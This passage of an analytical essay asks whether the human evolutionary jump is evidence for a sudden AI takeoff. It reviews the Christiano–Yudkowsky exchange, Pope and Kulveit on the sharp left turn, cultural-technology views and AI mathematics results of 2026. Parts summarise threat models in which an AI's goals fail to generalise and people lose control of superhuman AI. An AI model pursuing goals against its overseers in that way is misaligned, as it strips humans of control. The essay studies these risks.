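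### Did selection favour the takeoff itself?

The cultural brain model suggests that evolution may have selected for cultural abilities. Once the model's feedback loop between brains, knowledge and group size begins, selection favours the abilities that are growing rapidly, so the human case might be an example of runaway growth in something that evolution was optimising.

However, selection began to favour social learning strongly only once several conditions held, and their arrival is close to what Christiano means by a change in selection pressures. The fossils and tools also suggest that progress after that change was gradual. A comment under *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes much the same point, that evolution may have started to favour intelligence very late and then improved it continuously, at a rate that looks fast only on an evolutionary timescale.

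The essay itself reaches the opposite conclusion, that developers who aim directly at intelligence might get more jumps than evolution did. It pictures all possible designs as a landscape in which height stands for ability. Evolution can move only a short distance in each generation and can't take account of designs farther away. If ability changed greatly within a few such steps, the landscape must contain cliffs. A process that always moves in the direction of greatest improvement should be more likely to meet a cliff than one that moves for other reasons.

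This is a fair objection to the idea that optimising something guarantees smooth progress. But it assumes that individual ability jumped within a few genetic steps, and the evidence for that is poor. Human power rose most steeply in the last 10,000 years, when people's genes changed very little. The rise was sudden, but not because a small change in brain design produced a large gain in ability.

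### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's post point by point in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepts that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people are trying to produce it. But he objects that Christiano's argument starts from ignorance. In his view, Christiano notes that evolution worked differently, sets the human case aside, and then returns to smooth progress as the default without showing which curve AI should follow instead.

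Yudkowsky argues that the human case is evidence about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Selection can add only a limited number of genes to a species in a few million years, yet the additions that separated humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor let them master many fields, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. He concludes that some fairly small addition to an ape's mind must have this effect, and that AI developers might find a similar one. He grants that humans also needed new ways of thinking that spread without any change to the brain.

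Human evolution shows that a small set of genetic changes can lead from an ape to a creature that can eventually build a nuclear plant, but people built one only after accumulating knowledge for a very long time. An AI system that gained a similar ability might not need that time, because the knowledge already exists.

Yudkowsky also rejects the assumption that a system with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. He asks for an example of a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, or of a cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. A better tool also does not always bring a proportional benefit, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day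 changes little if approval takes months.

These examples show that small differences in design can lead to large differences in outcome. But Amazon and Bitcoin are weak evidence about how abilities grow, because customers in their markets are drawn to whichever product others already use. Yudkowsky also picked striking cases after the fact, whereas AI Impacts searched for large jumps in technology and found them rare.

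His most relevant example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading human player at Go in 2016. He says it broke the trend in Go despite containing little that was new relative to earlier AI technology. Programmers had been trying to improve at Go for decades, so Christiano can't say that nobody was optimising for it. AI Impacts says it would expect more jumps around AGI if there had been a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure people had worked to improve. It mentions AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several games, as a possible case, but had not investigated it. A broken trend is weaker evidence if a company simply spent much more than its predecessors, as is also true of the kinks that Shulman proposed to look for.

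### Will developers overlook something simple?

Christiano's argument also depends on developers being better than evolution at finding simple, powerful improvements. Ngo is more sceptical of this claim than of the one about evolution. He points out that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of an early type of neural network. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for an ape.

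Christiano could answer that researchers in every field overlook good ideas, but sudden jumps in technology are still rare. Ngo replies that modern AI differs from most technologies because people set up a training process that adjusts the system's parameters automatically, rather than designing the details themselves. This gives him three reasons for concern.

An overhang can develop in AI because computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed. Suppose the performance of an old method rises with the fourth root of computing power, and that of a new method with the square root. A developer with 16 units of computing power who switches methods raises performance from 2 to 4. A developer who discovers the new method later, with 10,000 units, raises it from 10 to 100. If the idea only saved a fixed amount of computing power, it would matter less as hardware grew, and progress would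 be smoother. Ngo thinks AI was closer to this smoother case when programmers wrote much specialised knowledge into their systems, but that new ideas now mostly make better use of computing power. He suggests comparing AI with fields that depend on something whose price is falling exponentially, such as DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

Ngo also worries that researchers can more easily miss an important insight because they understand little of what training does inside a system. The last concern is that they may not be able to specify what they want. They can train a system on easily measured tasks and hope the skills carry over to others, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. The system's usefulness is then partly a by-product of training, much as science was a by-product of selection for survival.

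This objection challenges a central part of Christiano's comparison, but he can reply that developers also select for usefulness when they try out each finished model, keep what works and drop what doesn't. Ngo accepts that this has probably kept progress on track for the field as a whole, but worries that it will work less well for systems that generalise in ways nobody understands. Competition between wealthy laboratories also makes it less likely than in Minsky's day that the field will overlook an idea for several decades. But if the laboratories all copy each other's methods, they may all neglect the same idea.

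Shah thinks poor optimisation makes leaps less likely, the opposite of Ngo's view. Deeper understanding lets people find more fundamental insights, and those insights cause leaps, as happened with nuclear weapons. On this view, researchers with a poor understanding of their work should see smoother progress than researchers with a good one. Both effects could be real, since poor understanding makes a leap less likely at any given time but lets unused computing power accumulate in the meantime.

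### The sharp left turn

Pope set out to refute Soares's 2022 prediction of a sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities jump suddenly and its good behaviour fails to generalise along with them. Soares uses humans as the model for both parts. Selection for leaving many descendants gave apes hunger and sexual desire, not a wish for descendants as such. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than adopting the goal of leaving many descendants.

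Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy competition, rejects both parts of the comparison. On motives, Pope argues that humans in prehistoric Africa and humans today are more like separate training runs on different data than one trained system moved to a new setting, because each person learns from birth in the world they live in.

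On abilities, he compares two speeds of learning. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, while the gene pool of its species changes only a little with each generation. Pope estimates how much learning was going to waste before culture could preserve it:

1. A brain makes at least two updates (small adjustments in response to experience) per second.
2. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, compared with one for the gene pool.
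3. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

Pope concludes that the human jump needs no sudden improvement in the brain.

### Testing the estimate

One part in 10,000 is what a person would learn in about 18 hours out of 20 years. Even that small share would make culture advance 100,000 times as fast as genes, which can't have been true for most of prehistory. At that speed, each generation would add as much as two million years of genetic evolution does, but the toolmakers at Namorotukunan worked in much the same way for some 300,000 years.

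Either those hominins kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or an update to a brain contributes far less than an update to a gene pool, and both are likely. Most of what a brain learns is of no lasting use to anyone else, such as where someone slept last week. Much of what people do pass on is old knowledge that the next generation would have received anyway, so it adds nothing to the total. A generation of natural selection, meanwhile, tests many individuals at once. Pope thinks a brain's updates are probably better than evolution's, but nobody has a common unit for comparing them.

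His conclusion is better supported than his number. By his way of counting, culture would be as slow as genetic change only if the lasting share of learning fell to about one part in a billion. The history of farming is also direct evidence that culture can outpace genes.

### Does AI development waste as much?

Pope argues that AI development doesn't discard learning on anything like this scale. For each step that evolution took, every animal in effect went through billions of steps of learning, and the results were then lost. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than spreading it over millions of tiny models and deleting them all.

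AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards what its predecessors learned. But each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, then perfectly reusing the training of every earlier model would add only about 11 percent to the latest model's training (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If each uses twice as much, it would add about 100 percent, which is still far less than a factor of a billion.

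Pope also looked at systems in which an outer learning process shapes an inner one, as evolution shaped brains. Model-agnostic meta-learning used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner process. He therefore considers it implausible that developers would ever give an inner process a billion times the resources of the outer one.

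Developers now train AI models to reason at length before they answer, and readers of Pope's essay have debated whether this brings back a two-level structure. A model can do a lot of thinking between one correction and the next. But training can respond to the reasoning itself as well as to the result, while evolution has no access to an animal's thoughts. Each new chain of reasoning also starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas a newborn animal has none of its parents' learning.

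Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would make use of a comparable amount of previously wasted learning, and he thinks researchers should study these possibilities directly. In a comment under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he explained that he was rejecting both the use of the human jump as evidence for a jump in AI and attempts to defend evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

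### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, considers Pope's account of evolution somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers influence offspring in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Such channels have evolved repeatedly because they are useful. Kulveit therefore finds it surprising that a gain as large as the one Pope describes went unused for so long.

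Kulveit offers mirror neurons as evidence that the means to take it already existed. These brain cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and they make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. He thinks they could carry a great deal of information from parent to offspring. This is his weakest evidence, because a cell that responds to a familiar action need not help an animal learn an unfamiliar one. The chimpanzees that learned to use a vending machine by watching others support his case better, because they show that apes can learn skills from one another.

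Kulveit suggests that culture mattered because it was a new evolutionary process, not simply because it carried more data. People copy ideas from one another, and those ideas vary and compete. Once ideas spread faster than they died out, a second search for useful solutions began, much faster than the genetic one. It led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists.

To show why the difference matters, he imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits gains a magical power that raises fitness by 50 percent. The ancestors could already pass on far more than 128 bits but had not found the right ones, and their fitness would have jumped once somebody did. He compares language to a modem, which lets people send much more data through a telephone wire that already had the capacity to carry it.

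If the human jump was like this, AI might have one too. Kulveit does not claim to know that it was, and he is sceptical of anyone who draws strong conclusions about AI from human evolution. He objects that Pope's argument works only if we understand what caused the human jump, and we don't. Ten thousand generations of living with culture have also changed people so much that their present talents are poor evidence of what started the process. Similarly, chihuahuas are gentler than wolves, but that doesn't show that dogs exist because some ancient wolves were unusually harmless.

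### Pope's answer

Pope replied that the other channels are already at or near their limit, so they give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide. If each generation keeps nine-tenths of the knowledge it inherits and adds one new item, the stock levels off at ten items, because each generation then loses one item for every one it adds. If nothing is lost, the stock grows indefinitely. When the stock levels off, a brain's rapid learning raises the amount each generation knows but not how fast that amount grows in the long run.

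This fits what researchers have seen in chimpanzees, which learn from each other without building much on the results. Kulveit disagreed, arguing that if monkeys could copy much more than they do, their channels are not full, so something other than capacity must be holding them back, such as the drawbacks of learning more. Pope had also conceded that a store of wasted learning was necessary but not sufficient for the human jump, and that many other conditions may have had to hold. Kulveit objected that this made the theory harder to refute and its lesson for AI less clear.

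The start-up problem partly answers Kulveit's doubt that so large a gain could go unclaimed. But it also weakens Pope's case, because it means the human jump depended on getting past an obstacle as well as on the learning that was going to waste. Explaining the waste alone doesn't show whether AI has a similar obstacle.

Pope's theory also does not easily explain why growth accelerated again with farming and with industry, long after people had begun to pass on what they learned. He could reply that writing and printing saved more of each generation's learning. But then there were several accelerations, and the removal of one bottleneck explains only part of the human case.

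### The debate in 2025

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how developers train AI. He compares the human genome to the program that a developer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. But he thinks Pope's argument covers only one of three things that scientific progress requires. People must generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. Language models share ideas about as well as humans do. Byrnes says Pope's argument leaves out selection and open-ended accumulation.

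Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense and that judgement improves with practice. Pope had treated new experimental data as the main limit on how far an AI system could go beyond human knowledge. Byrnes regards judgement as at least as important, since some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements.

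In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet combine all three abilities to any significant degree, and that AI had not proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several. This weakens his argument less than it might seem, because he had already set apart fields like mathematics, where software can check a formal proof with certainty. His question is whether AI can judge ideas equally well in fields such as economics or military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

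Byrnes also proposes a replacement for the evolutionary analogy. He imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans with modern brains 100,000 years ago and leaves them alone for 5,000 generations. She has done the same with wasps and trees, which have sometimes surprised her, but never as much as humans do when she returns. They still have the brains she gave them, but they now have nuclear weapons, video games and contraception. Byrnes expects that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years away. He therefore thinks that humans got more than a one-time gain from starting to pass on knowledge.

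The story removes genetic evolution from the comparison, and so also removes Christiano's point about what selection favoured. It keeps the feature Byrnes cares about, a mind that keeps learning without anyone improving its design. Whether AI takes off suddenly is a separate question. Byrnes thinks the change to such systems will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Ev's humans spent about 90,000 of their 100,000 years as hunter-gatherers, so the story is better evidence that such learning can go very far than that it does so quickly.

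*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay from September 2025, tries to frame the whole dispute in terms of "slack", meaning how far a learning process can go before something corrects it. Evolution gave brains enormous slack, because whether an animal reproduced was almost the only feedback on what it had learned. The essay puts the slack for humans at 100,000 years. It asks how much slack AI training allows and whether anyone could measure it. Those questions would be more useful than whether AI resembles evolution, but answering them wouldn't settle the argument. As a comment under the essay points out, Yudkowsky and Soares would still be worried if the slack were small, because people might fail to use the control they had.

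Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution for two purposes in their 2025 book. The first is to discuss what an AI system will want, as in the example of contraception. Soares used this analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the interviewer asked why today's helpful chatbots should not reassure people. The second is to discuss a threshold in ability, for which the online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, uses humans and chimpanzees as evidence.

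The supplement concedes a good deal about thresholds to critics like Pope. It accepts that language and science may have transformed human life without being thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. The book's central argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. The supplement says this would happen whether AI improved quickly or slowly, so the argument does not need a fast takeoff. It treats a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early, and compares waiting for clear signs of danger to watching early hominins make fire and asking to be woken when someone is halfway to the Moon.

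### Which premises survive

Christiano and Pope give little reason to doubt that the biological change was small or that the gain came fast by evolutionary standards. The premise that the gain was vast also holds if "gain" means greater power over the environment. If it means improvement in what selection was favouring at the time, AI Impacts makes a good case that humans made no comparable gain for most of their history.

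Christiano's argument removes most of the reason to expect a jump in AI progress merely because humans had one, but it doesn't guarantee smooth progress. AI development could still resemble evolution in the relevant respect, and produce a jump, if developers neglect some ability for years because their tests don't measure it, and then find that it makes existing computing power far more useful.

Pope is right that little of the learning that goes into training models is wasted, but his estimate does not cover what happens afterwards. Kulveit drew attention to this later learning. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new chat and find that the model knew nothing about it. What a model works out during use can be lost, much as an animal's learning was, unless developers save it and train on it. The size of the resulting overhang depends on how much of the lost learning is new and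 worth keeping.

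## Does training on human culture put AI past the threshold already?

A language model may lose what it works out in a conversation, but it starts each one with much of what people have written. No hominin was born with anything comparable. Some people conclude that AI developers have skipped the threshold human ancestors had to cross before culture could accumulate, and that the human jump is therefore weak evidence for a jump in AI.

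### How two shortages sustained each other

The argument starts from the idea that humans surpass other apes mainly at learning from others, as the tests on toddlers and apes suggest. Early hominins faced Boyd and Richerson's start-up problem, because a talent for copying was of little use until there was culture to copy, and little culture built up without that talent. On this account, the human rise looks abrupt because culture and the talent for learning it began to speed each other up once something solved this problem.

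A language model never faces this problem. The text already exists, so the model benefits from the start of training from any skill in using it.

During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts its parameters slightly. A model that has learned only which words are common already does better than chance. Learning grammar and facts improves its predictions further, and following the reasoning helps near the end of a proof or a detective story. Each small gain in understanding the text improves prediction immediately, so the skill can grow gradually.

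Even early models trained on a large stock of human writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on 8 million web pages. A person reading eight hours a day, at two minutes a page, would need about 90 years to read them.

The human record also grows more slowly than the models do, at least until AI systems add much to it themselves. Developers have trained models on a growing share of the record, but the models' progress did not create that record. If feedback between learners and culture caused the human jump, AI should therefore improve more steadily.

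### Could the ability to use culture still arrive suddenly?

People who make this argument admit that a model can have access to nearly all human knowledge and still be unable to do much with it, and that the ability to use it might arrive abruptly. They consider an abrupt change unlikely because language models have improved fairly steadily, but steady improvement on one measure can produce a sudden change on another.

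Suppose a project takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. The table shows how often a system would finish it, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

A developer who tested only single steps would see a good system become slightly better, even as it went from useless to reliable on whole projects. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the change less sharp, but this ability could itself develop late.

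If such a change came, the existing stock of culture would make its effects faster. Humans with modern brains had to wait for knowledge to accumulate, but a machine would already have this overhang to draw on. Training on culture would then have removed the obstacle that delayed humans, but a jump would still be possible.

The written record is also only part of human culture. People learn much of what they know by watching colleagues and practising, and organisations depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A new way to collect this knowledge, such as recording people at work or letting robots learn by doing, could quite suddenly give AI a second large stock of it. Much of the written record is wrong or useless, so a system that became much better at telling which parts to trust could gain a great deal from text that earlier models were trained on.

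### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) draws a more radical conclusion from the dependence on human culture. It argues that a large model, like writing, print or a library, is a technology for using what other people know, and that it is a mistake to treat such models mainly as minds.

They also compare models to markets. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know about a product's supply and demand. The summary loses nearly all the detail, but people can act on it anyway. A language model similarly compresses a vast body of text into something that people can question, rearrange and translate from one style into another. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during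 training.

On this view, asking when a model will cross the line between ape and human makes as little sense as asking when a library will. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day explore the world, revise its beliefs and set new goals as people do. But they regarded the AI systems of early 2025 as very far from this, and denied that more data and computing power would turn large models into such agents. They argued that culture depends on inventive individuals: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." *LLMs as cultural technologies*, a blog post that collects several views, quotes Farrell as saying that this perspective pushes "Singularity thinking to one side". Farrell and Shalizi repeated the main claim in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

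They argue that thinking of models as cultural technologies should raise estimates of the models' possible impact. Print, for example, contributed to the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. On this view, if there is a threshold, it lies in how a whole society stores and combines knowledge, and people would cross it together with their machines. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's use of the printing press as a sign that another jump could be coming, because a technology that only improves transmission could still speed up the growth of knowledge.

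The weak part of this view is its sharp division between transmitting knowledge and producing it. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in situations rare or absent in their training data, though they also thought models might find connections between fields that no one had seen. By late 2026, AI systems were producing new results in mathematics with very little human direction. The comparison with libraries is still somewhat useful because these systems draw on a human record, but unlike libraries, they can also produce new knowledge.

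### Power through technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference in power to knowledge and tools, and they count AI among the tools. The archaeological record supports their explanation, because most of the growth in human power came after brains had stopped growing.

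They conclude that the usual practice of placing a chimpanzee, a human and a superintelligent machine on one scale is misleading. People can add AI to their own abilities, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They expect the system alone to be far better at few practical tasks. Chess is an exception, they say, because a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's choice.

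This account leaves room for a threshold in AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, in which each rung lets people handle more tasks with less programming. They accept that a new rung could arrive suddenly, but it would change the world only after people built products with it, adopted them and reorganised their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned them around production lines. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas the corresponding process for self-driving cars took more than twenty years because mistakes on the road can hurt people.

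So a jump in individual ability need not bring a jump in power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a disappointing new model is not enough reason to adopt the view that AI is a normal technology. Most of the argument would still hold if new models were good. Kapoor, who co-wrote the guide, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain power in the world only through the choices of people and institutions.

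*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes its predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply grants that the original may be closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

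Human history also gives their view only limited support. It shows that accumulated technology brings power, but until now only people could use most of that technology. We therefore can't infer from history who will hold the power when some tools can use the others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, partly because badly controlled AI would be too unreliable to make business sense and partly because governments can regulate it. They may be right, but these are claims about companies and laws, and the comparison between humans and other apes provides no evidence for them.

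### Can an imitator surpass the people it imitates?

Inherited culture might also limit AI, because a model that learns only from people may never be able to know more than they do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) made a version of this claim, arguing that there was no reason to believe a model trained purely by imitation would exceed the people it imitated.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a counterexample in chess. They trained a model only on records of games, and it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They achieved this by making the model choose its most probable move more consistently, so that its moves varied less than the players' did.

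Suppose that in each difficult position, 60 percent of players find the best move and the rest make a variety of mistakes. A model that copies this mixture finds the best move 60 percent of the time, so it gets ten such positions right in a row only about once in 165 attempts. A model that always plays the most popular move gets all ten right. It avoids the players' individual mistakes using only what they already knew between them.

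*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill selection, a model learns from many specialists and imitates the right one for each question. In skill generalisation, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single source had combined. The framework leaves out skill discovery, or finding something that was in none of the sources.

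These findings refute the idea that a model can be no better than its best teacher. Models could still be limited to what all their teachers know together. To exceed that limit, AI would have to add something new to that knowledge.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a good test because mathematicians keep careful track of what nobody has proved. According to *The month AI conquered math*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models of January 2026 at about the level of a contest problem. He also said, in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that they were not very good at number theory.

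The main results that followed are in De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and several posts by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, including *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Result | Problem dates from |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about equal distances between points | 1946 |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the behaviour of fluids | Listed as a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000 |
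| 6 October | 372 results, including the Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 (Unique Games) |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | 1859 |
| 23 November | Proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | 1970s |
| 24 November | Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | 1960s |

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If a solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because one can guess a single value and follow the rules from there. The conjecture concerns puzzles that are slightly imperfect. For any small *ε*, given enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − *ε* of the rules from one in which no assignment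 satisfies more than *ε*. (NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.)

The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. One is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

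Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, but reported that it invented a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes normally used in the field. She still thought a more natural proof might exist.

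The training data contained no proof of the conjecture, because nobody had one. The system produced the proof, and a computer checked it, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether experts find it persuasive. This is enough to refute the strict ceiling.

Denoising also can't explain all the results, because in some cases the experts shared a mistake. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n* to the power *ω* steps when *n* is large. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident *ω* was 2. OpenAI's model proved that *ω* is exactly 9/4, whereas a system that adopted the most popular expert opinion would have answered 2.

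Many of the proofs probably recombine human techniques, as most human proofs do, but a new combination that settles an open question is new knowledge. The human contribution is still very large. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that the systems' success depends on theories that mathematicians built and rebuilt over centuries. People also posed the famous problems. Like human mathematicians, the AI systems extended a culture they had inherited.

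De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails that test so far. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This suggests that mathematicians have not yet absorbed the result, a process Tao regards as the slowest stage. But it doesn't show that nobody knows more than before, since people who once had to assume the hypothesis can now rely on it.

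### Why new theorems do not show a threshold

These results came so quickly that AI may seem to have crossed a threshold in 2026. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's own report, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September), that a model whose training began on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters expected one in 2035.

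If that forecast had been a measured trend, the proof would count as a discontinuity of about nine years, a little below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare. But a forecast is only what people expected, and they can be surprised even when progress has been smooth.

The choice of problems also exaggerates the jump. Open problems are the ones people haven't been able to solve. Suppose humans have solved every problem below 100 on a scale of difficulty, and 400 famous open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 120. A system whose skill rises by a steady 5 points a month solves none of the open problems on its way from 0 to 100, then 100 in each of the next two months.

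Some evidence suggests that many problems lay just beyond human reach. Aaronson says that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the October results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. The edge of human knowledge is then a threshold in a sense, because a small gain in skill greatly increases the number of new theorems. But this threshold reflects where people had stopped, and it doesn't imply that the system's mind changed suddenly.

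The results also came in a series. Between the Erdős disproof in May and the autumn releases, an internal OpenAI model solved another ten significant open problems, as Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he traces the first signs back a decade to AlphaGo and describes an acceleration since then. Acceleration is compatible with a threshold, but it would also occur if steadily growing investment produced steadily better systems.

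To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare several models on the same problems and know what went into training each one. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. These figures show how little effort each proof took once the model existed, but not whether a slightly smaller or less trained model would have solved nearly as many problems or almost none.

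Even a clear jump in mathematical ability would not necessarily be a jump in power. One of the October results is a way to multiply large numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. It lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For numbers a billion digits long, that reduces the formula's value by less than one part in a trillion. Other results may turn out to be very useful, but we can't identify them by counting theorems.

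Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can check a finished proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower progress where new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing or economic policy. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is below weapons grade, so even in his comparison the danger is that the same process might be able to enrich uranium further.

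## Could AI systems build a cumulative culture of their own?

The mathematical results of 2026 extended a body of knowledge that people had built. AI systems would have a cumulative culture of their own if they kept building on each other's discoveries without people supplying the next idea. They might then gain from culture what human ancestors did. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* sets out a series of objections and replies about whether that gain can happen a second time.

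### Can the gain from culture come twice?

As sceptics argue, a lineage can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, and people have already done so. But this doesn't rule out further improvements. Yudkowsky points out that every improvement is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new improvements have kept coming.

His reply, that humans may be only 1 percent past the threshold, depends on people being poor at copying knowledge from one another. A physicist spends about twenty years in education to absorb part of what earlier physicists knew, and much of what she works out is lost when she dies. Developers can copy a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file. Copying could therefore be much better than it is among humans, though the 1 percent is a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

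The next objection is that the first 1 percent may have brought most of the benefit. That depends on what the 1 percent is a share of. If it is a share of each person's own discoveries, we can measure knowledge in lifetimes of thought. In a population of a hundred million that shares nothing, each person can draw on one lifetime's worth. If everyone shares 1 percent, each generation adds a million lifetimes' worth to the common stock, and if they share everything it adds a hundred million. The first 1 percent therefore multiplies what a person can draw on by a million, while the other 99 percent multiplies it by only a hundred. The first step is bigger in this case, but another factor of a hundred would still be enormous.

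Now suppose people share everything they discover, but only 1 percent of their shared knowledge survives into the next generation. If each generation adds one unit, the stock levels off at about 1.01 units. It levels off at 2 units if half survives and at 100 if 99 percent survives. Raising survival from zero to 1 percent therefore adds only about 0.01 units, and nearly all the benefit comes from the last few percentage points.

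Modern societies look more like the first case. Libraries preserve published knowledge well, but most of what people learn at work never reaches anyone outside their workplace. AI might therefore gain more by pooling what its copies discover than by remembering more reliably. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) uses a formal model to study whether small differences in the ability to communicate can produce large differences in what a population learns over generations. In the model, the relationship between communication and learning is smooth but nonlinear, so it could be steep, but there is no point at which accumulation suddenly begins.

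Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence, the printing press, is weak. Printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, about three centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and much else changed in between.

Yudkowsky also considers whether generality could be the one-time gain instead. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a theorem states that a mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general. He finds this less plausible than the argument from communication. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The paper would then contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person still lacked.

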